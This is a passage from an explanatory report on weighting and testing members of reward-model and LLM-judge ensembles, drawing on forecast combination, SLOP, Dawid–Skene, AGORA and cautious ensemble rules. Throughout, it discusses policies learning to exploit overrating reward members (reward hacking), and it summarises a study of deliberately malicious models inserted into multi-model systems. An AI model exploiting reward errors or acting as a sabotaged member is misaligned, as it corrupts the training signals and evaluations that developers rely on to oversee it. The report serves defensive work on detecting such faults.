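The *calibration score* is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the one observed between the expert's stated chances and the true values, if those chances are right. *Cooke's Classical Model* (de Nooy, 2025) gives an example with ten true values. The score is 0.83 when 1, 4, 4 and 1 of them fall into the expert's four ranges, and 0.39 when the counts are 1, 6, 2 and 1. An *information score* rewards narrow ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, but is zero if the calibration score is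 below a cutoff. The analysts choose the cutoff that gives the combined forecast its highest score on the seed variables.

One of the studies asked five experts about Dutch office rents. Portfolio manager 1 was the best calibrated, at 0.33, and received all the weight. Managers 2 and 3 had calibration scores of 0.15 and 0.02, and two risk analysts scored below 0.01. Cooke and Goossens removed each expert in turn and recalculated the weights:

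| Expert removed | Original weight | Calibration of the combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0.33 |
| Manager 1 | 1 | 0.15 |
| Manager 2 | 0 | 0.74 |
| Manager 3 | 0 | 0.33 |
| Either risk analyst | 0 | 0.33 |

Removing manager 2 more than doubled the calibration score, even though this expert had no weight. Managers 1 and 3 made a better pair than managers 1 and 2, but the method's cutoff meant it could not include manager 3 without also including manager 2, who was better calibrated. Manager 1 alone scored higher than any combination the cutoff allowed. Removing manager 2 let the method combine managers 1 and 3.

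A test that only rescaled the existing weights would have found no effect, since manager 2's weight was already zero. Rescaling and refitting measure different things, so anyone who reports a leave-one-out result for fitted weights should state whether the weights were fitted again. TU Delft's *Expert selection* notes that removing one expert can also alter the information scores of the rest, which are inputs to the weights.

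The weights also depended heavily on individual seed variables. For eight of the 16, removing that variable alone changed the combined forecast by about as much as the experts differed from one another. A small trusted set could make the weights of an AI ensemble just as unstable.

Cooke and Goossens found that performance weights beat both equal weights and the best single expert in 27 of 45 studies. But they used the same seed variables to set the weights and to judge the result, which favours fitted weights. Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, tested performance weights on seed variables left out of the fitting and concluded that their superiority "can no longer be claimed". Later out-of-sample comparisons have been more favourable to performance weights.

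Larger panels are less sensitive to the removal of one expert. De Nooy's bachelor's thesis removed each expert in turn from 49 studies, which had between 4 and 48 experts each. With 21 or more experts, the calibration of the performance-weighted forecasts hardly changed, so removing one bad expert from a large panel may have no visible effect.

### What carries over to reward models and judges

The mathematics of forecast ensembles applies directly to reward models. In a reward model trained with the standard loss, the difference between two responses' scores is the predicted log-odds that people prefer one to the other. Averaging several such models' scores is therefore the same as forming a logarithmic pool of their predicted preferences. This helps explain why a single extreme reward can dominate a mean. It also means a developer can treat human preferences as outcomes and calculate each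 member's importance with an ordinary scoring rule.

Labels are much scarcer than forecast outcomes, however. The COVID-19 comparison had 21,800 forecasting tasks, although those from neighbouring states and successive weeks were surely not independent. In Kohli's test of nine judges, the largest gain from removing a judge was barely distinguishable from zero, even with 1,000 labelled items. Programs can check code or mathematical answers cheaply, but for qualities such as honesty or good advice, someone usually has to pay for each label.

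A member's average importance may depend on a few extreme cases, even with many outcomes. In *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts*, Cooke (2026) finds that experts' errors appear to have very fat tails, and shows with simulated data that averages of such errors may never converge. Rare but enormous overratings by a reward model could cause the same problem.

The largest difference is that a policy in training changes its responses to raise its reward, whereas a virus does not respond to how modellers score its spread. In the earlier three-response example, the defective member scored every response correctly except the exploit. If we take the sound member's scores as the truth, the ensemble's squared error on an exploit is 2.6², or 6.76, and removing the defective member eliminates it. The defective member's importance is therefore about −0.07 when exploits make up 1% of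 responses and about −1.5 after training, when they make up about 22%, though neither the members nor their weights have changed.

Updating the weights as new outcomes arrive helps only if the weights change quickly enough. Budescu and Chen simulated forecasters who relied on different clues, then made one clue useless. Over the next 20 events, the share of positive contributors who relied only on the clue that still worked rose only from 33% to 40%. A policy can shift towards an exploit within one training run, so a developer would need new labels on the policy's current responses throughout training.

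## How can a defective member be told from a useful dissenter?

Giving a member more weight makes the ensemble's choices worse if the member is defective and better if it is a useful dissenter. A developer cannot tell which it is from the members' scores alone, and so needs some evidence of true quality. The most direct source is a *trusted set*, a small collection of items with reliable labels. Without one, a developer can infer reliability from how the members agree, but only by assuming that most members are sound and that their errors are largely independent.

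### Reading the sign from labelled pairs

Suppose the trusted set contains pairs of responses, and a label states which response in each pair is better. Let mⱼ be member j's score for the better response minus its score for the worse one, and let M be the same difference in the combined score. If we read scores as log-odds, as the standard training loss for reward models allows, the ensemble gives the correct choice a probability of σ(M). By the chain rule, moving a small share of the total weight to member j changes the logarithm of that probability at the rate

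(1 − σ(M))·(mⱼ − M).

The term mⱼ − M is the member's deviation, now measured in the direction of the correct answer. The term 1 − σ(M) makes a pair count more when the ensemble was uncertain or wrong about it. If the average over the trusted set is positive, more weight on member j would help.

In the five-member example, member 5 prefers response A by 2.8 and the ensemble prefers it by 0.44. If the label favours A, the rate is 0.39 × 2.36 = +0.92. If the label favours B, the rate is 0.61 × (−2.36) = −1.44. A sound member is sometimes wrong, so one pair proves little, but the developer can use the sign of the average rate over many pairs to judge the member.

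However, an average can hide a specialist that is reliable only on some texts. To find such differences, Li and colleagues count a judge's score as good if it falls within a set distance of the human score, then train a classifier to predict this from the text's length, readability, topic and similar features. A developer with enough labels can more simply calculate the rate of good scores for each type of item.

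### Fitting weights to labels

Wang, Liu and Koike-Akino (2026), in *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP*, use labels to set all the weights at once. SLOP stands for "sharpened logarithmic opinion pool". It gives response y a probability proportional to

exp(Σ ωᵢsᵢ(y)),

where sᵢ(y) is either a reward model's score or the log-probability that a language model gives to the response. An ordinary logarithmic pool has weights that are never negative and sum to one. SLOP drops both conditions. Larger weights concentrate the probability on fewer responses, and a negative weight turns a member's preferences upside down, which Wang and colleagues intend for reward models that point the wrong way.

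The method for finding the weights has four steps:

1. Sample several responses to each calibration prompt from one language model, the *reference model*.
2. Record every member's score for each response, along with a *gold reward*, such as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one.
3. Set every weight to 1 and calculate how often the pool would select each response. (The calculation subtracts 1 from the reference model's weight, because the responses already come from that model.)
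4. Change each weight in the direction that raises the average gold reward of the selected responses, and repeat. The experiments used 500 rounds.

The direction in step 4 is a weight sensitivity, the derivative of the average gold reward with respect to ωⱼ. This derivative equals Cov(g, sⱼ), where g is the gold reward. The covariance runs over the sampled responses to each prompt, weighted by how often the pool selects them. It is the same covariance as in the section on training, with trusted labels as the measure of quality. An optional penalty on large weights adds another term to the direction. SLOP measures the covariance, adjusts the weights slightly and measures it again.

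For questions with two possible answers, Wang and colleagues also derive the best weights directly. Let Lᵢ be the log-odds that member i gives to the correct answer. If these log-odds follow a joint normal distribution across questions, with means μ and covariance matrix Σ, the best weights are proportional to

Σ⁻¹μ.

If the members' log-odds are uncorrelated, each member's weight is proportional to the mean of its log-odds divided by their variance. A member that is right by a steady margin gets a large weight, a member that outputs pure noise gets zero weight, and a reversed member gets a negative weight because its mean is negative.

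### A reward model of known accuracy

Wang and colleagues tested SLOP on bad reward models by pairing LLaVA-1.5-7B, a model that answers questions about images, with an artificial reward model whose accuracy they controlled. They fitted the two weights on 200 questions from ScienceQA, a multiple-choice science benchmark, and tested them on another 4,041. LLaVA alone was right 63.4% of the time when it sampled its answer and 66.1% when it always gave its most likely one.

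When the reward model was very accurate, the fitted weights gave LLaVA almost no influence. As the reward model got worse, the reward model's weight shrank, reaching zero at an accuracy of about 40%, roughly the level of random guessing on these questions. Below that point the weight became negative and the pool's accuracy rose again, because a reward model that usually favours a wrong answer helps to rule that answer out. When the researchers did not allow negative weights, the reward model's weight stayed at zero and the pool's accuracy fell back to about LLaVA's own level.

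The sign of the weight correctly identified a reversed member here, but the reward model's error rate was deliberately kept the same in the calibration and test questions. A real reward model might be reversed on only one kind of question, and a calibration set without that kind would give it a positive weight.

### When a sound member gets a negative weight

In the second, less tidy test, four small language models scored candidate solutions to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, by average log-probability per token. Each model served in turn as the reference model that generated the candidates. Wang and colleagues fitted the weights on 200 problems and tested them on 1,119.

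| Model that wrote the candidates | Its own accuracy | Accuracy, all weights 1 | Accuracy, fitted weights | Weight of Gemma-3 | Weight of Qwen2 | Weight of Qwen3 | Weight of Phi-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 43.7% | 55.5% | 62.8% | −0.04 | 2.55 | 10.2 | 33.9 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 44.1% | 56.0% | 66.0% | −9.44 | −2.36 | 1.94 | 35.0 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | 63.6% | 71.6% | 76.9% | −3.55 | 12.7 | 17.0 | 17.1 |
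| Phi-3.5-mini | 81.5% | 84.3% | 84.3% | 4.65 | 6.81 | 6.12 | 8.82 |

Fitted weights beat fixed ones by 5 to 10 points in three of the four cases. Their gain was only 1 to 3 points over the best simple method, which picked the candidate with the highest score from one model or from the plain sum. Fitting the weights gave no improvement when Phi-3.5 was the reference model.

Gemma-3's weight ranged from −9.44 to +4.65 depending on which model wrote the candidates, even though nobody had tampered with Gemma-3. Qwen2's weight also changed sign. The paper gives no margins of error for these weights, so some of the variation may be chance. Still, a member's fitted weight depends on the other members and the candidates, so its sign alone can't show that the member is broken.

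Correlation can produce a negative weight by itself. Suppose two members' margins for the correct answer have averages of 1 and 0.5, each with a standard deviation of 1. On their own, the members are right 84.1% and 69.1% of the time. If the correlation between their margins is 0.6, the formula Σ⁻¹μ gives weights in the proportion

(1 − 0.6 × 0.5) : (0.5 − 0.6 × 1) = 0.7 : −0.1.

The weaker member is sound but gets a negative weight. Both scores contain much of the same error, so subtracting a little of the weaker score cancels some of that error while removing only a little signal. This raises accuracy only from 84.1% to 84.3%.

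The same effect occurs when statisticians combine measurements or forecasts. For two unbiased measurements, *Combination of measurements and the BLUE method* (2016) shows that the less precise one gets a weight of zero when their correlation equals the smaller standard error divided by the larger, and a negative weight when the correlation is higher. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (2025) notes that highly correlated forecasts are likely to get negative weights unless the analyst forbids them. Under that constraint, a sound but redundant member may get a weight of zero.

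To tell a redundant member from a reversed one, a developer can check each member alone as well as in the ensemble. The average of mⱼ over the trusted set shows whether the member's own scores favour better responses, and the rate given earlier shows whether giving it more weight would help the ensemble.

| Member's own scores favour better responses? | Would more weight help? | Likely explanation |
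|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | A useful member, perhaps a dissenter |
| Yes | No | Redundant, or already overweighted |
| No | Yes | Inaccurate, but its errors offset those of others, as with some forecasters |
| No | No | Noise or a reversed preference |

Only the last row is good evidence of a defect. A member in the second row may still deserve less weight, but the developer has no reason to suspect a bug or sabotage.

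### How many labels do the weights need?

Fitted weights are estimates, so their error adds variance to the combined forecast. For two forecasts, *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (2026) gives this extra variance as the variance of the estimated weight times the variance of the difference between the forecasts. This is the paper's explanation for why estimated "optimal" weights so often do worse than equal ones. Limiting weights to between 0 and 1 introduces a small bias but removes much of the variance.

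The problem is worst when members are nearly interchangeable, because many sets of weights then fit the labels about equally well. When Gemma-3 wrote the GSM8K candidates, the estimated covariance matrix was close to having no inverse. Weights computed as Σ⁻¹μ gave 43.4% accuracy, slightly below Gemma-3's own 43.7%, while gradient ascent on the same 200 problems gave 62.8%. Kohli found that correlation-based weights were similarly unstable, raising the nine judges' accuracy on RewardBench from 92.7% to 94.1% but lowering it on AlphaNLI.

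A single weight per member can also miss a dissenter whose vote is informative only in combination with others, for instance when two other judges disagree. The most flexible alternative is a table with a separate prediction for every combination of verdicts, but seven yes-or-no judges can produce 128 combinations, and the developer needs labels for each. In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) compared such tables with simpler methods that give each judge a weight or reliability score. They used a pool of seven judges and tested four benchmarks with five amounts of labeled data each. The simpler methods had lower error in 16 of the 20 cases, and the difference was statistically clear in 11.

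Zhu and colleagues also built artificial data in which the correct label depended on the combination of six judges' verdicts. On this data, the table's mean squared error fell from 0.224 to 0.061 once there were enough labels to cover all the combinations. A developer with a few hundred labels should therefore probably start with one weight per member, and look for special combinations only when there are enough labels to cover them.

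### Inferring reliability from agreement

Many developers have thousands of scored items and almost no labels. The *Dawid–Skene* method (1979) estimates each judge's reliability from the scores alone. It treats each item as having an unknown true category and gives each judge a *confusion matrix*, a table of how often the judge reports each category when each category is true. The expectation–maximisation (EM) algorithm can start from the majority's answers, use them to estimate every judge's confusion matrix, use those matrices to revise the answers, and repeat until the estimates settle.

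A confusion matrix can describe a judge that reverses the scale, so Dawid–Skene can use even that judge's ratings if most of the other judges are sound. But the method has many unknowns to estimate, because each judge's matrix has 20 free probabilities on a five-point scale.

Ahn (2026), in *AGORA*, reduces this to five numbers per judge by using the order of the scale. The method borrows a model from educational testing in which each item has a hidden quality θ, and judge i gives a rating of at least k with probability

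σ(αᵢθ − βᵢₖ).

The *discrimination* αᵢ measures how sharply the judge's ratings rise with quality. The thresholds βᵢₖ describe how the judge uses the scale, and a lenient judge has low thresholds. AGORA uses EM to estimate the judges' parameters and the items' qualities jointly. When it scores an item, each judge's influence is proportional to αᵢ² times a factor that depends on how well the judge's scale separates items of about that quality. AGORA also learns how dimensions such as coherence and relevance are related, so ratings on one dimension can improve estimates on another.

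In this model, a constant offset shifts the thresholds and does no harm. Random noise lowers αᵢ, which reduces the judge's influence. A reversed judge should end up with almost no influence, but its influence can't become negative because αᵢ must be positive.

Ahn tested AGORA on news summaries (SummEval), dialogue responses (Topical-Chat) and translations (WMT22). Ahn drew 100 random pools of five judges from ten language models and measured the rank correlation between each method's scores and human ratings.

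| Method | SummEval, 50 items | SummEval, all | Topical-Chat, 50 items | Topical-Chat, all | WMT22, 50 items | WMT22, all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.518 | 0.543 | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.441 | 0.434 |
| Dawid–Skene | 0.514 | 0.561 | 0.702 | 0.717 | 0.420 | 0.438 |
| Mean without the least-agreeing judge | 0.538 | 0.562 | 0.719 | 0.710 | 0.452 | 0.437 |
| AGORA | 0.545 | 0.568 | 0.728 | 0.729 | 0.450 | 0.439 |

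AGORA beat the mean in every column, but never by more than 0.03. Dawid–Skene was worse than the mean with 50 items and better with the full datasets, as expected of a method with so many unknowns. Ahn also proves that Dawid–Skene generally needs more items than a version of AGORA with discrete quality levels, even when both models are correct. For one set of simulated judges on a five-point scale, the calculated ratio of items needed is about 12 to 1.

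Dropping the judge that agreed least with the others did nearly as well as AGORA, and slightly better in one column, so the judge that disagreed most in these pools was usually less useful than the others. But the pools contained ordinary models of varying quality, with no sabotaged judge and no known expert dissenter. The result therefore doesn't show that the rule can tell those two apart.

### What agreement methods assume

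Both Dawid–Skene and AGORA assume that judges' errors are independent given an item's true quality. In the earlier made-up panel, five judges are each right 70% of the time, but A, B and C always give the same answer. The best fit to these votes treats A, B and C as perfect. D and E each agree with them on 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 58% of questions, so Dawid–Skene would rate both as about 58% accurate. It would therefore give almost no influence to the only judges whose answers don't duplicate another judge's.

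Kohli's results fit this concern. On MNLI, where the nine judges' errors overlapped heavily, Dawid–Skene scored 70.7% and a plain majority vote scored 72.0%. On AlphaNLI, where the errors overlapped a little less, Dawid–Skene scored 89.5% and the majority vote 88.7%. AGORA held up better under a milder violation of the assumption. For each benchmark, between 39 and 46 of the 100 pools contained two judges from the same family, and AGORA beat the mean in an average of 96% of those pools.

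Agreement methods also need most judges to score in the right direction, because reversing every judge's scores would leave the pattern of agreement unchanged. AGORA settles the direction by checking that its estimates correlate positively with the judges' mean. Ahn acknowledges that the method inherits any bias all the judges share, and recommends keeping human evaluation where the stakes are high.

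Because of these assumptions, agreement is a poor way to judge a single dissenter. Any method based on agreement would rate the dissenting Thai bar examiner as unreliable, whether or not the low marks were deserved. A trusted set needs correct labels that cover the items where the dissenter differs, but it does not need independence or a sound majority.

### Malicious members and outside supervisors

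*Among Us* (Yang, Ding and colleagues, 2026) studies deliberately harmful members in systems of cooperating language models. These members generate answers rather than judge them, so the results apply only indirectly to reward models and judges. The researchers added a malicious model to a group of five specialised versions of Qwen2.5-7B. They made malicious models by prompting, by altering internal activations, by fine-tuning on bad answers, and by reinforcement learning with the reward reversed.

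The damage depended on how the models were combined. Average performance fell most, by up to 35%, in systems that route each question to one model. It did not fall in a system that averaged the models' next-word scores, which Yang and colleagues attribute to each model's small share of the result.

They then compared two kinds of defence for systems that route questions or exchange text. In the first, an outside supervisor, either an LLM judge or a reward model, scored every member's first answer and disabled the lowest-scoring members. In the second, which had no outside supervisor, models that exchanged text voted on which members looked suspicious, and routing systems fell back on a second-choice model. On average, the supervisors' recovery rate was 4.5% higher.

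Most of that advantage came from the routing systems, which had no vote. Averaging the published scores for the two systems that did vote gives 51.8% with voting, 52.7% with the LLM judge and 51.7% with the reward model. The system in which a language model chose who answered averaged 47.0% with the fallback and 56.1% with a supervisor. So the experiments support outside supervision over a crude fallback, but they show little difference between outside supervision and an internal vote when only one member in six is malicious.

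Some systems also performed better after the intervention than before the attack. One text-based system's coding score was 64.3% originally, 56.4% with a malicious member, and 87.9% after the LLM judge disabled the lowest scorers. Removing the malicious member cannot explain the whole gain. The judge may also have disabled sound but weak members, which helps performance but is not the same as identifying the malicious one.

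### A test procedure

No published standard exists for testing a member in this way. The following procedure combines the methods above with ordinary statistics.

1. **Standardise the scores** over a large reference set, as described earlier.
2. **Change each weight.** On the trusted set, move 1% of the total weight to each member in turn, then remove each member in turn. Record both the margin and the choice.
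3. **Compare the effects with chance.** For the small shift, randomly reverse the member's preference on each pair, recalculate the average rate, and repeat thousands of times. This shows what a member with the same spread but no knowledge of quality would do. A sound member should come out above that range and a reversed one below it, while pure noise should fall inside. For removal, look only at the items that changed between right and wrong. If removal has no real effect, each is as likely to have improved as to have worsened.
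4. **Correct for testing several members.** With nine members, *Holm's method* compares the smallest p-value with 0.05/9, the next with 0.05/8, and so on, stopping at the first failure. It remains valid even though the tests share the same items.
5. **Inspect before removing anything.** Read the items on which the suspect changed the outcome.

Kohli used the same logic as step 3 to test how much of the correlation between judges came from shared item difficulty. Shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty reduced the average correlation from 0.391 to 0.060, so shared difficulty explained only a small part of it.

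The removal test needs more labels than most trusted sets contain. Let p be the share of items whose correctness changes when a member is removed, and d the net gain in accuracy. The standard formula for paired comparisons gives the number of items as

n = [a√p + b√(p − d²)]² / d²,

where a sets the significance threshold and b the power, which is the chance of detecting a real effect. For nine tests at an overall level of 0.05, a is 2.77, and for 80% power, b is 0.84.

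Kohli's largest gain, from removing Gemini 2.5 Pro, was 1.3 points, and its confidence interval implies that p was about 4.1%, or roughly 27 of the 1,000 items corrected and 14 spoiled. Putting p = 0.041 and d = 0.013 into the formula gives

n = (0.561 + 0.170)² / 0.000169 ≈ 3,200.

Without the correction for nine tests, the developer would need about 1,900 items. With the correction and only 1,000 items, the chance of detecting a true gain of 1.3 points is about 23%. Even 3,200 items may be too few, because the largest of nine estimates is usually an overestimate. If the true gain were half as large and p stayed the same, the developer would need about 12,700 items.

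Most of those items don't need labels. The developer can calculate the ensemble's choice with and without a member before labeling, and items on which the choice stays the same cannot affect the difference. For choices between two responses, 4.1% of 3,200 items is about 130 labels per member. Testing all nine members would take at most about 1,200 labels, and fewer if the same items change for several members. The developer should also reserve some labels to confirm the result, since the labels used to pick out a suspect will overstate the evidence against it.

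Inspection can then reveal the cause. A member that gives the same item different scores on repeated runs is probably noisy. Unreadable outputs recorded as zeros suggest a problem with the parser. Disagreements that cluster around one feature, such as a missing citation, may reflect a standard left unsettled in the scoring guide, and people have to decide whether they want that standard. If the member is plainly wrong, the developer can repair it, lower its weight or remove it.

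If the ensemble will guide training, giving a reversed member a negative weight is riskier than removing it. With a negative weight, the policy would earn reward for any response that the member scores very low, including strange responses on which the member's scores are meaningless.

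## How does weight sensitivity compare with disagreement?

Disagreement identifies suspicious responses, while weight sensitivity identifies the member behind a result. A developer can measure disagreement without labels and penalise it during training, but this can also penalise good responses that one member scores too low. Neither signal reveals an error that all the members share.

### Why members disagree on unfamiliar responses

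Suppose a developer trains five reward models on the same preference pairs from different random starting points. The training loss pushes the models towards similar scores on responses like those in the training data. Nothing pushes them to agree on unfamiliar responses, so differences left over from the random start can produce very different scores. High variance in the scores therefore suggests that a response is unlike the training data and that the combined score is partly a guess.

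This reasoning is less convincing for a panel of LLM judges. The judges may disagree about an ordinary answer because they apply different standards, as the Thai bar examiners did, or because one judge is noisy. The variance alone doesn't show which. Even for reward models, the warning may be weak. Afrin and Shihab cite a 2022 study by Gleave and Irving in which an ensemble's estimated uncertainty was only weakly related to its error.

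### Two rules that act on disagreement

Coste and colleagues tested two ways of making an ensemble cautious. *Worst-case optimisation* gives each response the lowest score that any member gave it. *Uncertainty-weighted optimisation* subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean:

mean − λ·variance,

where a larger λ means a larger penalty for disagreement. In the five-member example, the variance is 1.004 for response A and 0.034 for response B.

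| Rule | Score for A | Score for B | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1.00 | 0.56 | A |
| Lowest score | 0.40 | 0.20 | A |
| Mean − 0.1 × variance | 0.90 | 0.56 | A |
| Mean − 0.5 × variance | 0.50 | 0.54 | B |

The variance penalty changes the choice once λ exceeds 0.44/0.97, or about 0.45. This threshold depends on the scale of the scores. If every member's scores were ten times larger, the means would grow tenfold and the variances a hundredfold, so the threshold would fall to 0.045.

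The lowest-score rule ignores member 5's inflated 3.0 for A, but it still picks A because member 5 also gave B its lowest score, 0.2. Coste and colleagues argue that this rule prevents overoptimisation as long as at least one member does not overestimate the true reward. That condition holds here if A's true quality is 0.5 and B's is 0.65, since the rule overrates neither response. A is then the worse response, and the rule picks it because it underrates B by more.

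### Members that score too low

Under the lowest-score rule, a low score from any one member is enough to reject a response. A constant offset in one member's scores is harmless when scores are averaged, but under this rule it can make that member alone determine the result. If member 1's scores were all 10 points lower, they would always be the lowest, and the other four members would have no effect.

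Offsets also distort the variance penalty. If member 5 added 10 to every score, the variance would rise to 25.0 for A and 14.6 for B, and the threshold for λ would fall from 0.45 to 0.04. The flip weight would not change.

A reversed member causes more trouble. If four members report a response's true quality q and the fifth reports −q, the mean of 0.6q still ranks responses correctly. The lowest score is q or −q, whichever is smaller, so the lowest-score rule prefers a response of quality 0 to one of quality 2. The variance is 0.64q², so with λ = 0.5 the penalised score is

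0.6q − 0.32q².

This score peaks at a quality of about 0.94 and then falls, so a response of quality 2 scores −0.08 and ranks below one of quality 0. Both cautious rules do worse than the plain mean here, although removing the reversed member would fix the ranking under any of the three.

The variance penalty can also have the opposite fault of allowing moderate overrating. Raising one member's score by a small amount changes the penalised score at the rate (1 − 2λd)/k, where d is that member's deviation from the mean and k is the number of members. With λ = 0.5, raising a member's score further lowers the penalised score once the member is more than 1 point above the mean. Member 5's score of 3.0 for A is past that point. If member 5 had given A 1.75 instead, A's penalised score would be 0.62 and A would beat B. A policy trained against this rule could therefore learn to exploit moderate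 overratings instead of extreme ones.

How much underrating matters depends on whether the developer is training a policy or choosing between fixed candidates. Yan, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs*, argue that in the long run, training suffers less from scores that are too low than from scores that are too high. That is plausible when the policy can find other good responses to replace the underrated one, which is impossible in a choice between two fixed candidates. They also consider the pure worst case too conservative, so they optimise a weighted sum of the policy's reward under one main estimate and its reward under the least favourable member. Over long training runs, this gave an average accuracy about 4% higher than standard training. In the five-member example, however, any mixture of the mean and the lowest score would still pick A, because A wins on both.

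### The 2023 experiments

Coste and colleagues used a simulated setting so that they could measure true quality at scale. A reward model with 7 billion parameters, trained on human preferences, took the place of human raters and labelled pairs of responses to 46,000 prompts. The researchers then trained much smaller reward models, most with 44 million parameters, on those labels. In one condition, they included wrong labels at a rate that imitated how often human raters disagree.

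In best-of-n selection, all three rules produced the gains reported earlier. The two cautious rules had an advantage mainly with noisy labels, where they avoided the overoptimisation that occurred with the mean.

In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules reduced overoptimisation, and adding a KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without a notable loss of quality. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times larger, which substantially reduced performance. Training against the mean roughly tripled the variance among members when labels were clean and multiplied it by 2.5 when they were noisy. With the variance penalty and noisy labels, the variance rose by only about 20%.

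Coste and colleagues read this as a hint that the policy was exploiting members that overrated its responses. The explanation fits, but average variance could have risen because of one member or several in turn. The members' separate deviations would have shown which. The experiment also had no deliberately broken member, so it tested these rules only against ordinary training differences.

Researchers at Google reached a less optimistic conclusion in *Helping or Herding?*, using human preference data for two of their three tasks. They pretrained five language models at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, and then fine-tuned each one five times per task, which gave 25 reward models for each task and size. On familiar data, the 25 models were almost equally accurate, with a standard deviation of at most 1.2 percentage points.

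Reward models with different pretraining diverged under optimisation. When two of them each picked the best of 16 responses, they chose different ones more than half the time. Reinforcement learning lowered the agreement further, especially with a weak KL penalty. An accuracy test on ordinary responses would have missed these differences.

Ensembles whose members differed in pretraining did better than ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning. With the largest reward models on a summarisation task, best-of-n selection beat the starting policy's summaries 90% of the time using a pretraining ensemble, 87.3% using a fine-tuning ensemble and 85.3% using a single reward model. The rule for combining scores made little difference. Taking the mean was usually best or close to it, and taking the lowest score was generally worse, though cautious rules did slightly better with smaller reward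 models on that task.

The members still shared some errors. Training a chat assistant against the ensemble raised the share of answers in list format to about 50%, compared with roughly 8% in the human preference data. In the summarisation task, summaries doubled in length. When the reward was factual accuracy, the policy learned to write short summaries with fewer numbers. Most members favoured the lists and all of them favoured the other changes, so a variance penalty had little effect. The researchers suggest that all the reward models extrapolated in the same wrong direction on these unfamiliar responses. High variance may therefore indicate that a response is unfamiliar, but low variance does not rule this out.

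### One formula for the penalties

The cautious rules began as heuristics. Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from one principle. Imagine an adversary who wants to make a response's score as low as possible by changing the members' weights. The adversary can choose new weights for every response, but pays b times the KL divergence between the new weights and the original ones. With k equally weighted members, the lowest total the adversary can reach is

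−b·log[(1/k) Σ exp(−rᵢ/b)].

The adversary gets there by making each member's weight proportional to exp(−rᵢ/b), so the members with the lowest scores gain the most.

When b is very large, changing the weights costs too much and the result is the mean. When b is close to zero, all the weight goes to the harshest member and the result is the lowest score. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the formula becomes

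mean − variance/(2b),

which is uncertainty-weighted optimisation with λ = 1/(2b). Hahami and colleagues use the same b as in the KL penalty on the policy, so a developer would not have to tune λ separately. They do this for simplicity and note that the two values could differ.

The derivation also connects disagreement to weight sensitivity. When b is large, the adversary changes member j's weight from wⱼ to about wⱼ(1 − dⱼ/b), where dⱼ is the member's deviation. Because the weighted squares of the deviations sum to the variance, this lowers the score by variance/b. The penalty for changing the weights adds back half of that, which leaves a net reduction of variance/(2b). A variance penalty is therefore a weight sensitivity, measured in the direction that lowers the score most and recalculated for every response.

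In the five-member example with b = 1, the adversary cuts member 5's weight on A from 20% to 2% but raises it on B from 20% to 28%. The scores become 0.70 for A and 0.54 for B, so A still wins, as it does for every value of b. The adversary gives more weight to low scores regardless of which member they come from, so it raises the weight of member 5's low score for B just as it raises the weight of the sound members' modest scores for A.

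The variance penalty with the same b, which means λ = 0.5, picks B. It gets the right answer here only because the normal approximation fails. Four of A's scores are close together and one is far above them, and squaring the deviations treats that outlier as if a score equally far below the others were just as likely. With λ = 1, A's penalised score is −0.004, although no member scored it below 0.4. Hahami and colleagues warn about this effect, since no reweighting of the members could produce such a score.

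The formula's caution is also the developer's assumption. Hahami and colleagues show that a standard Bayesian treatment of the same uncertainty reverses the signs, giving b·log[(1/k) Σ exp(rᵢ/b)], so that disagreement raises a response's score. The members' scores don't determine which version to use. The argument for the cautious version is that training pushes the policy toward overrated responses.

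Five scores give a poor estimate of a variance. Under the normal assumption, the relative error for k members is √(2/(k − 1)), or about 71% for five members. Reducing it to 20% would take 51 members. Hahami and colleagues still recommend the variance formula for small ensembles, because estimates of a distribution's finer shape would be even worse. Their paper is theoretical and has no experiments.

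### Newer tests

Recent tests give little reason to prefer the cautious rules to a plain mean. Afrin and Shihab had a small language model write 32 solutions to each of 320 school mathematics problems, then compared rules for combining five judges on 120 of the problems. The mean selected a correct solution 10.0% of the time. The lowest score and the variance penalty each did so 10.8% of the time, a difference of one problem. Only about 3% of all the solutions were correct, so the test could have missed a modest advantage.

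*RewardUQ* (2026) compares four ways of estimating a reward model's uncertainty, including two kinds of ensemble. Each method attaches an interval to every score, and a prediction counts as confident if the intervals for two responses don't overlap. The scoring rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best. The size of the underlying model and its earlier training mattered most, and methods that added small scoring layers to a frozen model worked much better if that model had already been trained to score responses. The study did not train any policies, so it doesn't show whether better intervals prevent overoptimisation.

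Several of these studies also try to remove offsets. *RewardUQ* and *Helping or Herding?* train their ensembles with a term that keeps scores centred near zero. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), which uses cautious ensembles as baselines for another method, standardises each of five members' scores before combining them. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) extends the lowest-score rule to a method that trains policies on preference pairs without a separate reward model. The ensemble members are trained policies, and the paper centres their implied rewards for each prompt before taking the lowest.

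Another objection is that ensembles take too much compute for reinforcement learning, because every member must score every new response. Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) raise this in *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF*. They instead train one reward model to predict a range of plausible rewards, adjust the range's width on held-out data, and give responses with wide ranges less influence on training. In their example, a reward model gives a padded answer 20 points and a good, brief one 8. The average for the group of four responses is 9, so standard training would encourage the padded answer and discourage the good one.

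The method avoids the extra computation of an ensemble, but without members to compare, it can't trace an error to one of them. The guarantee that the ranges are wide enough also depends on new responses resembling the held-out data, which becomes less likely as training changes the policy.

### Choosing between the two signals

| | Disagreement | Weight sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| What it identifies | A response that members score differently | A member that changes a result |
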